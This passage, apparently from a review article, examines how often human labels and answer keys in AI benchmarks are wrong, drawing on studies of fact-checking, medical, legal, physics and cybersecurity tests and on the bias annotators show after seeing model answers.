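Scoring against the original labels would count a model error in all 344 pairs, but the reviewers found a clear model error in only one in five. That proportion doesn't apply to model errors in general, because GPT-4o mini had already removed answers the model had argued for badly. The reviewers had also read the model's argument for its answer, which may have swayed them. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% mislabelled or ambiguous pairs to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and didn't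 review most pairs.

When the models were clearly wrong, they often made the kinds of mistakes people make. In 47% of the 68 model errors, the model missed a detail of the statement, and in 37% it misinterpreted the evidence.

The reviewers' disagreements also show how hard these checks can be. The reviewers were researchers and spent about four minutes on each pair, but they agreed on only 52% in the first round. In 106 of the 344 pairs, nearly a third, one reviewer called the reasoning correct, the other called it incorrect, and both said nothing was debatable. Seo and colleagues went back over these cases and, according to the paper's appendix, revised 65 of them. The main text instead gives 65 as the number of cases in which the reviewers agreed about the reasoning but not about whether anything was debatable.

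Removing the ambiguous pairs and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models here too. MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of check, fell from second to fifth out of nine. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer on 85% of the cleaned-up pairs but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Neither model had helped select the pairs, so the lower agreement is some independent evidence that the ambiguous pairs are harder to settle.

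In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a smaller study of scientific citations, two annotators relabelled 49 of each other's deliberately distorted citations without seeing the original labels. Kappa was above 0.6, and a machine-learning expert who reviewed the labels on which they agreed found that almost all were correct. This suggests that careful annotators seldom make the same mistake. However, the sample was small, and the annotators knew that the citations were faulty. They only had to identify the fault, whereas someone checking ordinary citations must first notice that there is one.

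### Which causes count against objectivity?

The bad labels in these studies have four main causes, some of which are compatible with each item having one correct answer. The simplest is that the annotator missed part of the text. The NIST judge who chose "no support" for the Joe Jonas sentence overlooked a statement in the passage. In a PAWS item labeled consistent, the source says that a man was born with his twin Charles, but the generated text refers to "his twin father Charles". These items still had a correct answer, and most annotators would probably switch to it if someone pointed to the words.

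Converting older labels can introduce errors even when the annotators made no mistake, and such errors don't count against objectivity either. BEGIN's annotators originally decided whether a source entailed a reply, contradicted it, or did neither. TRUE merged the last two labels into "inconsistent". A reply such as "That sounds interesting" neither follows from the source nor conflicts with it, so "neither" is correct, but "inconsistent" is doubtful. This may help explain why BEGIN had the highest error rate of the four datasets, although Nahum and colleagues don't report how many errors the merger caused. Conversion doesn't always cause many errors. PAWS had the lowest error rate, even though its labels originally recorded whether two sentences were paraphrases, which is a stricter test than consistency.

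A judge who marks the Harry Styles sentence as supported because it is true has broken the rule to use only the passage, and the correct label is still "no support". But readers need some background knowledge to understand almost any text. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the document supports the statement only if the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United. If the instructions don't say how much knowledge to assume, two careful people can give different answers without either making a mistake.

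Unclear boundaries are the strongest evidence that the task is not objective, because they mean the question as written has more than one defensible answer. If a document gives a figure of 1,000.3 and the statement gives 1,000, whether the document supports the statement depends on how much precision the evaluator requires. A rule about rounding would settle that case, but it is harder to write a rule for cases such as a statement that the document only hints at.

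Seo and colleagues' sample contained 159 ambiguous pairs and 117 clear labelling errors, even after the filter had removed many unclear statements. But this ratio depends partly on how reviewers handle doubt. Nahum and colleagues' reviewers discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them, so some items that Seo and colleagues would have called ambiguous were probably counted as annotator or model errors.

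## Can experts verify claims that take research to check?

When a claim comes without a passage that settles it, even an expert may not find the correct answer in the time available. In one recent test, specialists checking claims in their own fields were right on 60.8% of items with known answers when working alone and 90.9% after reviewing evidence from language models.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

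*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied "deep research reports", the long surveys that AI agents write after searching the literature. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and in a pilot a single hard claim could take hours to check. Small mismatches in expertise also made checking harder. For example, a PhD-level annotator who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about models that look up documents.

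For the main study, Huang and colleagues therefore recruited PhD students and let them choose the subject. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their field. Each student wrote six research questions, which three AI systems answered, and then picked one report from each system, choosing the three they felt most confident checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies there were five students. The students earned an average of about $30 an hour and received full pay only if they passed hidden checks.

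The experts could not check every claim, so they labelled about 40 per report. The selection favoured claims that were central to the report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. For each one, the expert saw the sentence in its full report and decided whether the published literature supported it, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The whole sentence counted as failed if any part of it did.

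Huang and colleagues hid 143 items with known answers among the 621 test claims. They made 120 of them by inserting an error into a real sentence. In one, they swapped the two papers that the report credited with findings about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. In a third, they changed a personality trait from one of several factors behind listening scores to the main one. This method takes little work because its designers only have to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The other 23 items were unaltered sentences that each cited a source for a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model checked each sentence against its source, and a person then confirmed the result.

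### A constant answer would have scored 84%

Working alone, the experts were right on 87 of these 143 items (60.8%). Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have been right on 120 (84%).

That comparison assumes two labels. Huang and colleagues merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" when they scored models, but they don't say outright that they did the same for the experts. They probably did, since they describe the known-answer items only as supported or unsupported. If they kept three labels, giving the same answer every time would have scored lower unless all 120 altered sentences had the same correct label. Some of the experts' mistakes would also be less serious, such as calling a false claim inconclusive.

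The experts missed at least 33 of the 120 inserted errors, more than a quarter, in subjects they had chosen themselves. Because there were only two labels, the totals imply that they caught between 64 errors, if they accepted all 23 true sentences, and 87, if they rejected all 23.

In ordinary use, an expert's label may be right more often than 60.8% of the time, because most claims in these reports are sound and most of the test claims were not. Among the test claims that nobody had altered, 27% were unsupported. Suppose the experts accepted 20 of the 23 true sentences and so caught 67 of the 120 errors. At those rates, they would be right on about 79% of claims in a set where 27% are unsupported. About one in six of the claims they marked "supported" would still be unsupported, which is a serious problem if the labels are meant to test whether a model can find errors.

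### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark for this task shouldn't treat an expert's first label as final. Their alternative, *audit-then-score*, works as follows:

1. Experts label every claim, which produces the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, called the challenger, checks every claim and writes a verdict with its evidence.
3. Wherever the model's verdict differs from the current label, the model's case goes to an auditor.
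4. The auditor compares the model's rationale with the one on record and changes the label only if the model's is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the model's original verdicts are scored against that version.

A model that is right where the expert was wrong can therefore get credit for its answer, if its evidence persuades the auditor.

In the study, the experts audited challenges to their own labels. The challenges came first from SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent running on GPT-4.1, and then from DeepFact-Eval, a checker that Huang and colleagues built, running on GPT-4.1 and later on GPT-5. The experts didn't know how good each model was. Their accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and then to 90.9%. The paper counts these as four rounds, but only three involved auditing, according to the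 abstract of the published version. The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the unaided round because the experts reviewed only disputed claims.

A breakdown of the experts' decisions shows how the first gain came about. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Expert alone | Model | Items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
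| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **143** | **115** |

The model was right on 104 items, or 73%. If the experts had accepted every challenge, they would also have been right on 104. They reached 115 because they accepted 32 of 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of 23 wrong ones. This is good evidence that they were weighing the arguments, at least with the weakest of the three models. Experts may have deferred more to the stronger models in later rounds, and the first-round figures can't rule that out.

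The last row contains the items that the expert and the model both got wrong. The procedure sends only their disagreements to the auditor, so even a perfect auditor could have produced correct labels for only 127 items, or 89%, until a better model disputed some of the other 16. If the expert and the model had erred independently, we would expect about 15 shared errors rather than 16, so their mistakes on these items were hardly related. However, the totals combine true and altered sentences and could hide a stronger relationship within either group.

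### Did the experts learn, or did the models help?

The experts saw the same claims again in later rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look or from knowing the literature better by then. Huang and colleagues say that growing familiarity made the later rounds cheaper. The study had no control group that spent the same extra time rechecking its own labels without any model's evidence, so its results can't separate these causes from the effect of that evidence.

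Huang and colleagues also replayed the data as if the experts had audited only a random quarter of the disputes in each round. Accuracy then reached 76.2% instead of 90.9%. The difference shows how much the benchmark depended on the revised labels, but it doesn't explain why the experts revised them.

About a month after the last audit, the experts labelled the ordinary claims again, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the old ones. They could see every model's verdict and reasoning, so this figure measures how consistently they responded to the same arguments, not whether their labels were correct. They also reviewed the known-answer items again, this time with an explanation of how each one was made, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. This is reasonable support for those answers, because the experts could compare the original sentence with the altered one and check the change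 directly. The support would be stronger if the explanation hadn't also revealed which answer to expect.

The checkers' published scores also need some caution, because the comparison favours DeepFact-Eval. It matched 83.4% of the final labels when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5, while the best rival, GPT-Researcher, matched 69.1%. But both versions of DeepFact-Eval had already challenged the labels and won some of those challenges, and GPT-Researcher never had the chance to. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is at least 14 points.

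### Inserted errors and natural ones

Huang and colleagues based the errors they inserted on mistakes they had seen models make, and some natural errors in the reports look much like the inserted ones. One report gave a correlation of 0.798 between students' engagement and positive emotions such as hope, but in the study it described, that correlation was for emotions about achievement in general, without separating positive from negative ones. An expert could miss this as easily as a number that had been changed on purpose.

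Even if planted errors are similar in kind to real ones, they may be easier or harder to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every tool missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on which types of error are planted, and Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

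The true items in *DeepFact* may also be unusually easy to check, since each made a narrow claim and cited its source. By contrast, one report made the broad claim that reinforcement learning is "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. No single paper settles that, and the expert had to read several recent surveys before labelling it inconclusive. The 23 true items don't test how well experts judge such broad claims.

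### Doctors and lawyers

*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into manuscripts of clinical trials. Peer reviewers found three on average.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger test with a better balance of right and wrong items. Each clinical note is either correct or contains one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Annotators with medical training made some of the errors by writing a wrong exam answer into a patient's story, and others by altering real hospital notes so that the new text contradicted at least two other parts of the note. Two doctors checked 569 notes without seeing the answers, and were right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. About half of the test notes contain errors, so giving the same answer for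 every note would be right only about 51% of the time.

The doctors scored lower, at 65.9% and 66.8%, when they also had to identify the sentence with the error. This means that the doctor with the higher yes/no score correctly said there was an error but picked the wrong sentence on about 14% of the notes. An evaluator who collects only yes/no labels won't notice when a label is right by accident.

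Both doctors did far better than the first-pass annotators in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). Those annotators, who were medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers, checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. A typical annotator marked only about 21% of the sections in which medical experts later confirmed an error. These confirmed errors are a less secure reference than planted errors because they depend on the experts, who reviewed only sections where an annotator, GPT-5 or the study's design suggested a problem.

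Missed errors on this scale can make a model's score much too low. Cecil and Freedman counted only 2% of GPT-5's error reports as correct when their reference was limited to sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, but 90% when they added the medical experts' decisions. The second figure may be somewhat too high, since those experts had read GPT-5's comments, but an evaluator relying on the first would have discarded a useful checker.

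For *VLAIR* (2025), the evaluation company Vals AI had practising lawyers answer 200 legal research questions with any tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied the reference answers, and other lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, while four AI products scored between 78% and 81%. Graders gave partial credit and often took marks off short answers that were correct but incomplete, so the lawyers' score doesn't mean they were wrong on 29% of the questions. Vals AI also acknowledges that legal research questions don't always have a fully correct answer that someone can write in advance. This makes the study weaker evidence about expert error than *MEDEC* or *DeepFact*, where each item had a definite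 answer.

### Starting from a blank page or judging between two cases

An expert who checks a claim from scratch has to search for evidence, with no clear point at which to stop. *DeepFact* counts a sentence as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it, so an expert may find good support for a claim and stop searching before finding the study that refutes it.

An auditor starts with two documented arguments about a claim and can open the sources behind each. For example, one report included the claim that the PILLAR trial of an injectable HIV-prevention drug found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred the injection to daily pills. According to the rationale against this claim, the trial was not due to finish until December 2025, and the press release cited for the figure never mentions it. Researchers can publish early results from an unfinished trial,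 so the press release is the stronger evidence, and anyone can check it by reading one page. Without that rationale, an expert would first have to suspect the sentence among dozens that looked just as plausible.

Comparing two cases also seems to take less skill than building one. When Huang and colleagues had their three agents audit one another, the result was always more accurate than the audited agent was alone. Accuracy differed little whether the stronger agent audited the weaker or the reverse, and seemed to depend mostly on the evidence in the two cases.

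Auditing can fail because a wrong argument can be persuasive. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the experts gave up a correct answer on 4 of the 23 items where they had been right and the model wrong. Cecil and Freedman warn of the same risk with their medical experts, some of whom saw no error until they had read a comment claiming one. Hiding where each argument came from helps. Huang and colleagues did this for 17 disputes between DeepFact-Eval and SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. The experts couldn't settle seven of them. In the other ten, they preferred SciFact's argument six times and DeepFact-Eval's four times, so they evidently weren't choosing the model's argument by default.

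Reviewers still disagree when they are given the evidence. When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section in Cecil and Freedman's study, they agreed 81% of the time, and two professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged five medical claims using the same research abstracts. For three claims, all five said that none of the abstracts was relevant. For the other two, five of the ten verdicts were also that no abstract was relevant. The sample is tiny, but the experts did not have to search for evidence, so the disagreement must have come from how they read the abstracts or from what they counted as relevant.

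Some of this disagreement is about what experts are asked, because evaluators choose different rules for claims that nobody has established or refuted. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, told experts checking news claims to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim, and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. *DeepFact* does the opposite and merges "inconclusive" into "unsupported". An expert who had read and perfectly understood all the surveys on construction scheduling would have to mark the sentence about reinforcement learning "true" under the *NewsBench* rule and "unsupported" under the *DeepFact* rule.

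## How often are the answer keys of expert-written tests wrong?

Researchers who recheck closed tests written by experts have found faults in about 6% of the questions on one well-known test and 60% on another. Human labels should be most reliable as ground truth on tests like these, where the answer key gives each question one answer, fixed in advance.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and the people who checked them found that about half were wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues manually rechecked part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from school mathematics to law, and estimated that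 6.49% of its questions contain an error. Errors at that rate mattered little when models failed a third of the questions, but models now fail fewer than a tenth, and the errors could account for most of those failures.

### Six physics tests

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked why language models scored badly on physics tests when physicists found them very capable in practice. They took text-only questions from six tests. Three of these, UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench, draw on public exercises and exams. The other three, HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, consist of new questions by specialists. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects.

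On four of the tests, physics PhD students reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed the failure to the model if the question was sound, the key was right and the model's answer was wrong. They recorded a *grader error* if the model's answer was right but the scoring had rejected it, and a *benchmark error* if the question or the key was defective, whatever the model had answered.

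| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 32 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 26 |
| **All six** | **194** | **95** | **19** | **308** |

On the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures were not due to model error. With HLE-Physics included, the count is 238 of 250, or 95%. These totals exclude CMT-Benchmark and CritPt because the table counts every faulty question that specialists found in those two tests, including those on which the model did well. The specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt.

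Some of the faults are obvious. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the key's author had the correct formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The key gives 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to choose an answer.

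Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and named the same cause in only 71% of the cases they reviewed. Most of their disagreements were about whether to blame the test or the grader. They agreed about whether the model was at fault in 174 cases (89%). A third review settled every disagreement. The students had read a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

### Correct answers that the scoring rejected

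In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the key gives √6P/18. These are the same number, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows:

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

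PHYBench's scoring program gave the answer a score of zero. The program counts the changes needed to turn the expression in the answer into the one in the key, so it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Of the 56 failures the students reviewed on this test, 40 were rejections of this kind. PRISM-Physics also scores answers by fixed rules, and its program rejected a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water, although a reviewer noted that the answer was identical to the key.

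Grader errors also lower scores, sometimes by much more than wrong keys do, but they don't count against the human key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity tests, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a test called SecEval. The test's settings allowed five tokens, or fragments of words, for each answer, but the service that ran the model refused any request for fewer than 16. The scoring program therefore searched 2,189 error messages for answer letters, a few of which happened to match the key. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

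The mistake can also raise a model's score. Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% on another task because the scoring program ignored any answer it couldn't read, and the only two it could read out of 1,000 were correct. Anyone who looked at the raw answers would have noticed either problem within minutes, whereas finding a wrong answer key requires someone who can solve the question.

### How 47.3% became 78.7%

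After the audit, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics, which left 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6-Sol's score, averaged over four attempts at each question, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Its correct answers per attempt went from about 95 to about 91, so the score rose only because there were fewer questions.

Removing questions with no usable key was reasonable, but it left a different test. GPT-5.6-Sol had already matched the key at least once, in up to five earlier attempts, on 104 of the 116 remaining questions. If the reviewers had instead repaired all 86 faulty questions, the model's score on the full 202 could have been anywhere from 45%, if it got all the repaired questions wrong, to 88%, if it got them all right. The upper part of that range is more likely, because Ansari and colleagues found that the model had often solved a question correctly when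 the key was wrong.

Removing questions can also change how models compare. The students checked only the questions GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so a faulty question stayed in the test if it lowered only other models' scores. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 points before the audit to 3.0 after it. Part of that lead may come from how the questions were chosen for review.

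CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence that bad keys and questions had lowered the score. Specialists in condensed matter theory repaired 29 of its 30 faulty questions and dropped one, so the test stayed almost the same size, and the grading method didn't change. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. But only one specialist reviewed each question, and specialists could use AI tools, so some of the new keys may contain mistakes that the model also makes.

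On CritPt, the published score was 32.3% on all 70 questions, and the corrected score was 87.5% on the 54 that specialists reviewed and kept. Repairing the questions explains little of this difference. The official key is secret, so the specialists worked out their own answers, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those before anyone changed a question. The official key or grading may therefore be at fault, but outsiders can't tell which without access to them. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt questions, and its newer model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version.

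### What an audit of failures misses

If reviewers check only the answers that were marked wrong, they will find only the wrong keys that differ from the model's answers. Correcting those keys can raise the model's score but never lower it. Where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the error stays in the test and the answer still counts as correct. As the earlier formula showed, these shared errors make the score too high.

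An audit that reviews only the questions a model failed on every attempt can miss many faulty ones. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found only 20 sound. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 questions, so at least 16 of those were faulty, and such an audit would have skipped them. A faulty question doesn't always have a wrong key, since the intended answer may be correct even if the question leaves out an assumption. The 86 faulty questions found in HLE-Physics, 43% of the test, are probably an undercount, because nobody reviewed the 104 on which the model had matched the key.

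A model should rarely match a wrong key by accident when the answer is a long formula. A match is more likely on a multiple-choice test, where there are only a few wrong answers, and on any test where the key's author made a natural mistake that a model would also make. A model may also have learned the wrong key from its training data.

### Reviewing every question

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by reviewing all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse had estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. For the new review, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several language models then tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. These experts did not treat agreement among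 the models as proof that a key was right.

The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys. Among the 1,832 questions that the experts did not accept at first, about half of the keys were correct. In this group, 37% of the mathematics keys and 38% of the biology and medicine keys were wrong. The experts left most of the physics keys in the group as uncertain, so they were much less willing to give a verdict than the students who reviewed HLE-Physics.

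One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key wrongly gave the brain's reticular formation as the site of the damage, and the experts changed this to the midbrain, where that nerve begins. A computing question, about the rate at which a language model would accept words drafted by an identical copy of itself, is more debatable. The original key was "less than 1" because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. The experts changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, although an engineer who had measured the rate might defend the original.

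Correcting the test raised the language models' accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items with a revised question or answer. After the corrections, the models were still right on only about half of the revised items, so the experts had not simply adopted the models' answers as the new key. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That model gained 8.2 points, no more than the other models typically did.

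*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) also reviewed every item in a test, one that asks models to translate English sentences into formal logic. In one part of the FOLIO dataset, 117 of the 275 reference formulas (42.5%) were wrong, including 29 with syntax errors, such as unmatched brackets, that a simple program could have caught. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% with corrected references.

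Such error rates are avoidable. Brunello and colleagues also checked 213 translations from a set of student exercises that instructors had validated with an automatic tool, and found no wrong formulas. About 8% of the English sentences were still ambiguous, which a formula checker could not have fixed.

### Real mistakes hidden by bad questions

Once models score about 95% on an older, easier test, developers often blame the remaining failures on errors in the test and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined whether the models were also making mistakes of their own. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen such tests and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong keys and removed bad questions to produce what they call *platinum benchmarks*,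 on which a perfect score should be possible.

Fourteen of the tests used only text and together supplied 3,062 questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of these (10%) because they were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written, and found 26 wrong keys (0.8%). Both totals are minimums, since the researchers didn't inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key. On simple material, then, flawed questions are much more common than wrong keys. One removed problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". A typical problem with a wrong key starts "You had 14 bags" and then asks how many bags there were, but the key gives the answer as 2.

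On most of the fifteen tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from errors in the test. The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the tests no model reached 100%. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A developer who dismissed the last 5% of failures as noise would have missed these mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, and newer ones may not make them.

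The physics audit also found real mistakes by the model. On one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly calculated the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals. On the original test, this would have been one of 98 failures, 90 of which were not the model's fault.

### When most models reject the key

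Experts can't recheck every question on every test, so auditors often look first at those where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Berriche and colleagues flagged a cybersecurity question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer against the key. This picked out 1,140 of 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them against official sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities:

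| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, models wrong | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong, models right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and confirmed 46. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models that had answered the questions, which might have biased it towards the majority answer. But it upheld the answer key in two cases out of three, so it did not simply favour the models' answers.

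In one clear error, the key gives 60 bytes as the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Most models correctly answered 52. In other cases, whether the key is wrong depends on which authority the evaluator trusts. One question is about the severity rating of a software flaw, and the official record contains two ratings from different US agencies. The key matches one, and most models gave the other. GPT-5.4 counted the key as wrong because the models' rating better fits the description of the flaw.

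Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, got a very different result. Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It estimates how the chance of a right answer depends on a test-taker's ability, and for a language model the version used here is:

P(model matches key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weakest models match the key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d = 0 the formula becomes c × (1 − σ), which falls as ability rises. They flagged an item if this second version fitted better, because it means that stronger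 models were less likely to match the key.

With answers from 114 models, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81% were judged to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments after reading arguments from models on each side, and it may share the biases of the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the answer key when neither answer was clearly better.

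The 81% is also weak evidence about factual tests, because only 32 of the flagged items came from the roughly 6,300 items in those tests. The other 842 came from tests where the task is to pick the best of several responses, often with labels produced by a mechanical rule. In one of these tests, the hardest chat items always pair a very short preferred response with a long rejected one. When the task was to write a program, the response labeled better was sometimes a single sentence restating the task.

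The few factual items show that a flag can mean several things. One asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. In the flagged items from MATH, a collection of competition problems, two of the options were the same answer in different formats. Six more items came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be right because two other experts had reached the same answer. On these questions the weaker models seemed to guess, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. If the keys are right, the best models sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

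One reason for the gap between 24% and 81% is that the cybersecurity method gave every model an equal vote, including several small ones, while Land and Bikel's gave the most weight to what the strongest models did. Another is the share of keys that were wrong. Suppose that a majority of models rejects 90% of wrong keys and 3% of right ones. On a 1,000-question test with 400 wrong keys, the majority would reject 360 wrong keys and 18 right ones, so 95% of its rejections would be correct. With only 20 wrong keys, it would reject 18 wrong ones and 29 right ones, so only 38% would be correct. A high share of wrong keys may explain why 86 of a single strong model's 98 failures on HLE-Physics led to a faulty question or key.

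When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert therefore has good reason to recheck the question, but not enough reason to change the key or delete the question. If Berriche and colleagues had deleted every question they checked, they would have lost 653 sound questions that most models get wrong, which are the most useful for measuring progress. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes removing 5.3% of the items in 15 Arabic test sets because three LLM judges all called them flawed. Some of the flaws are real, such as a key that gives NATO 15 members when it now has 32. Having the judges assess the items themselves is better than counting votes against the key, but it still carries some risk of deleting sound questions, because three models can share a mistake.

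When models reject a correct answer key, the most likely reason is a tempting wrong option. To rule this out, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If several models still reject the key, that is stronger evidence of an error. Their flags tended to match the errors that Gema and colleagues had marked in MMLU, but Song and Park still recommend that a person check each flagged question.

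Researchers can also use known wrong labels to find models that have learned a test's mistakes. On the preference tests, the choices of the model Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while those of similar models matched 38%. Skywork-Reward V2 may have been trained on the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests.

Agreement between models and an answer key is weaker evidence for the key than it seems. If 3% of Land and Bikel's unflagged items were also mislabelled or had no single best answer, there would be about 550 bad items among them, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. A review of only the flagged items would then have missed roughly two in five of the bad ones.

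## Does seeing the model's answer first change the human's label?

People who see a model's answer before choosing a label tend to shift towards that answer, both on factual checks and on questions of interpretation. This can correct human mistakes, but it can also lead annotators to adopt the model's mistakes. The wrong label then becomes the reference label, and the model's wrong answer is counted as correct. Reference labels should therefore be independent of the model they are used to score.

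Suppose a model and an annotator label the same 1,000 yes/no items. Each is right on 900, and their errors are independent. The annotator then sees the model's labels and adopts them on 60 of the 90 items where only the model was right, and on 30 of the 90 where only the annotator was right.

| | Blind | After seeing the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 870 |
| Only the model right | 90 | 30 |
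| Only the annotator right | 90 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |
| **Model's score** | **82%** | **91%** |

The annotator's accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, and the model's score is now close to its true accuracy of 90%. That closeness is a coincidence, since an annotator who copied all the model's answers would give it a score of 100%. The new labels also favour this model over others. A second model that is right on 90% of items, with errors unrelated to the annotator's, would score only 84.4% against these labels.

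### Blind, corrected and marked labels

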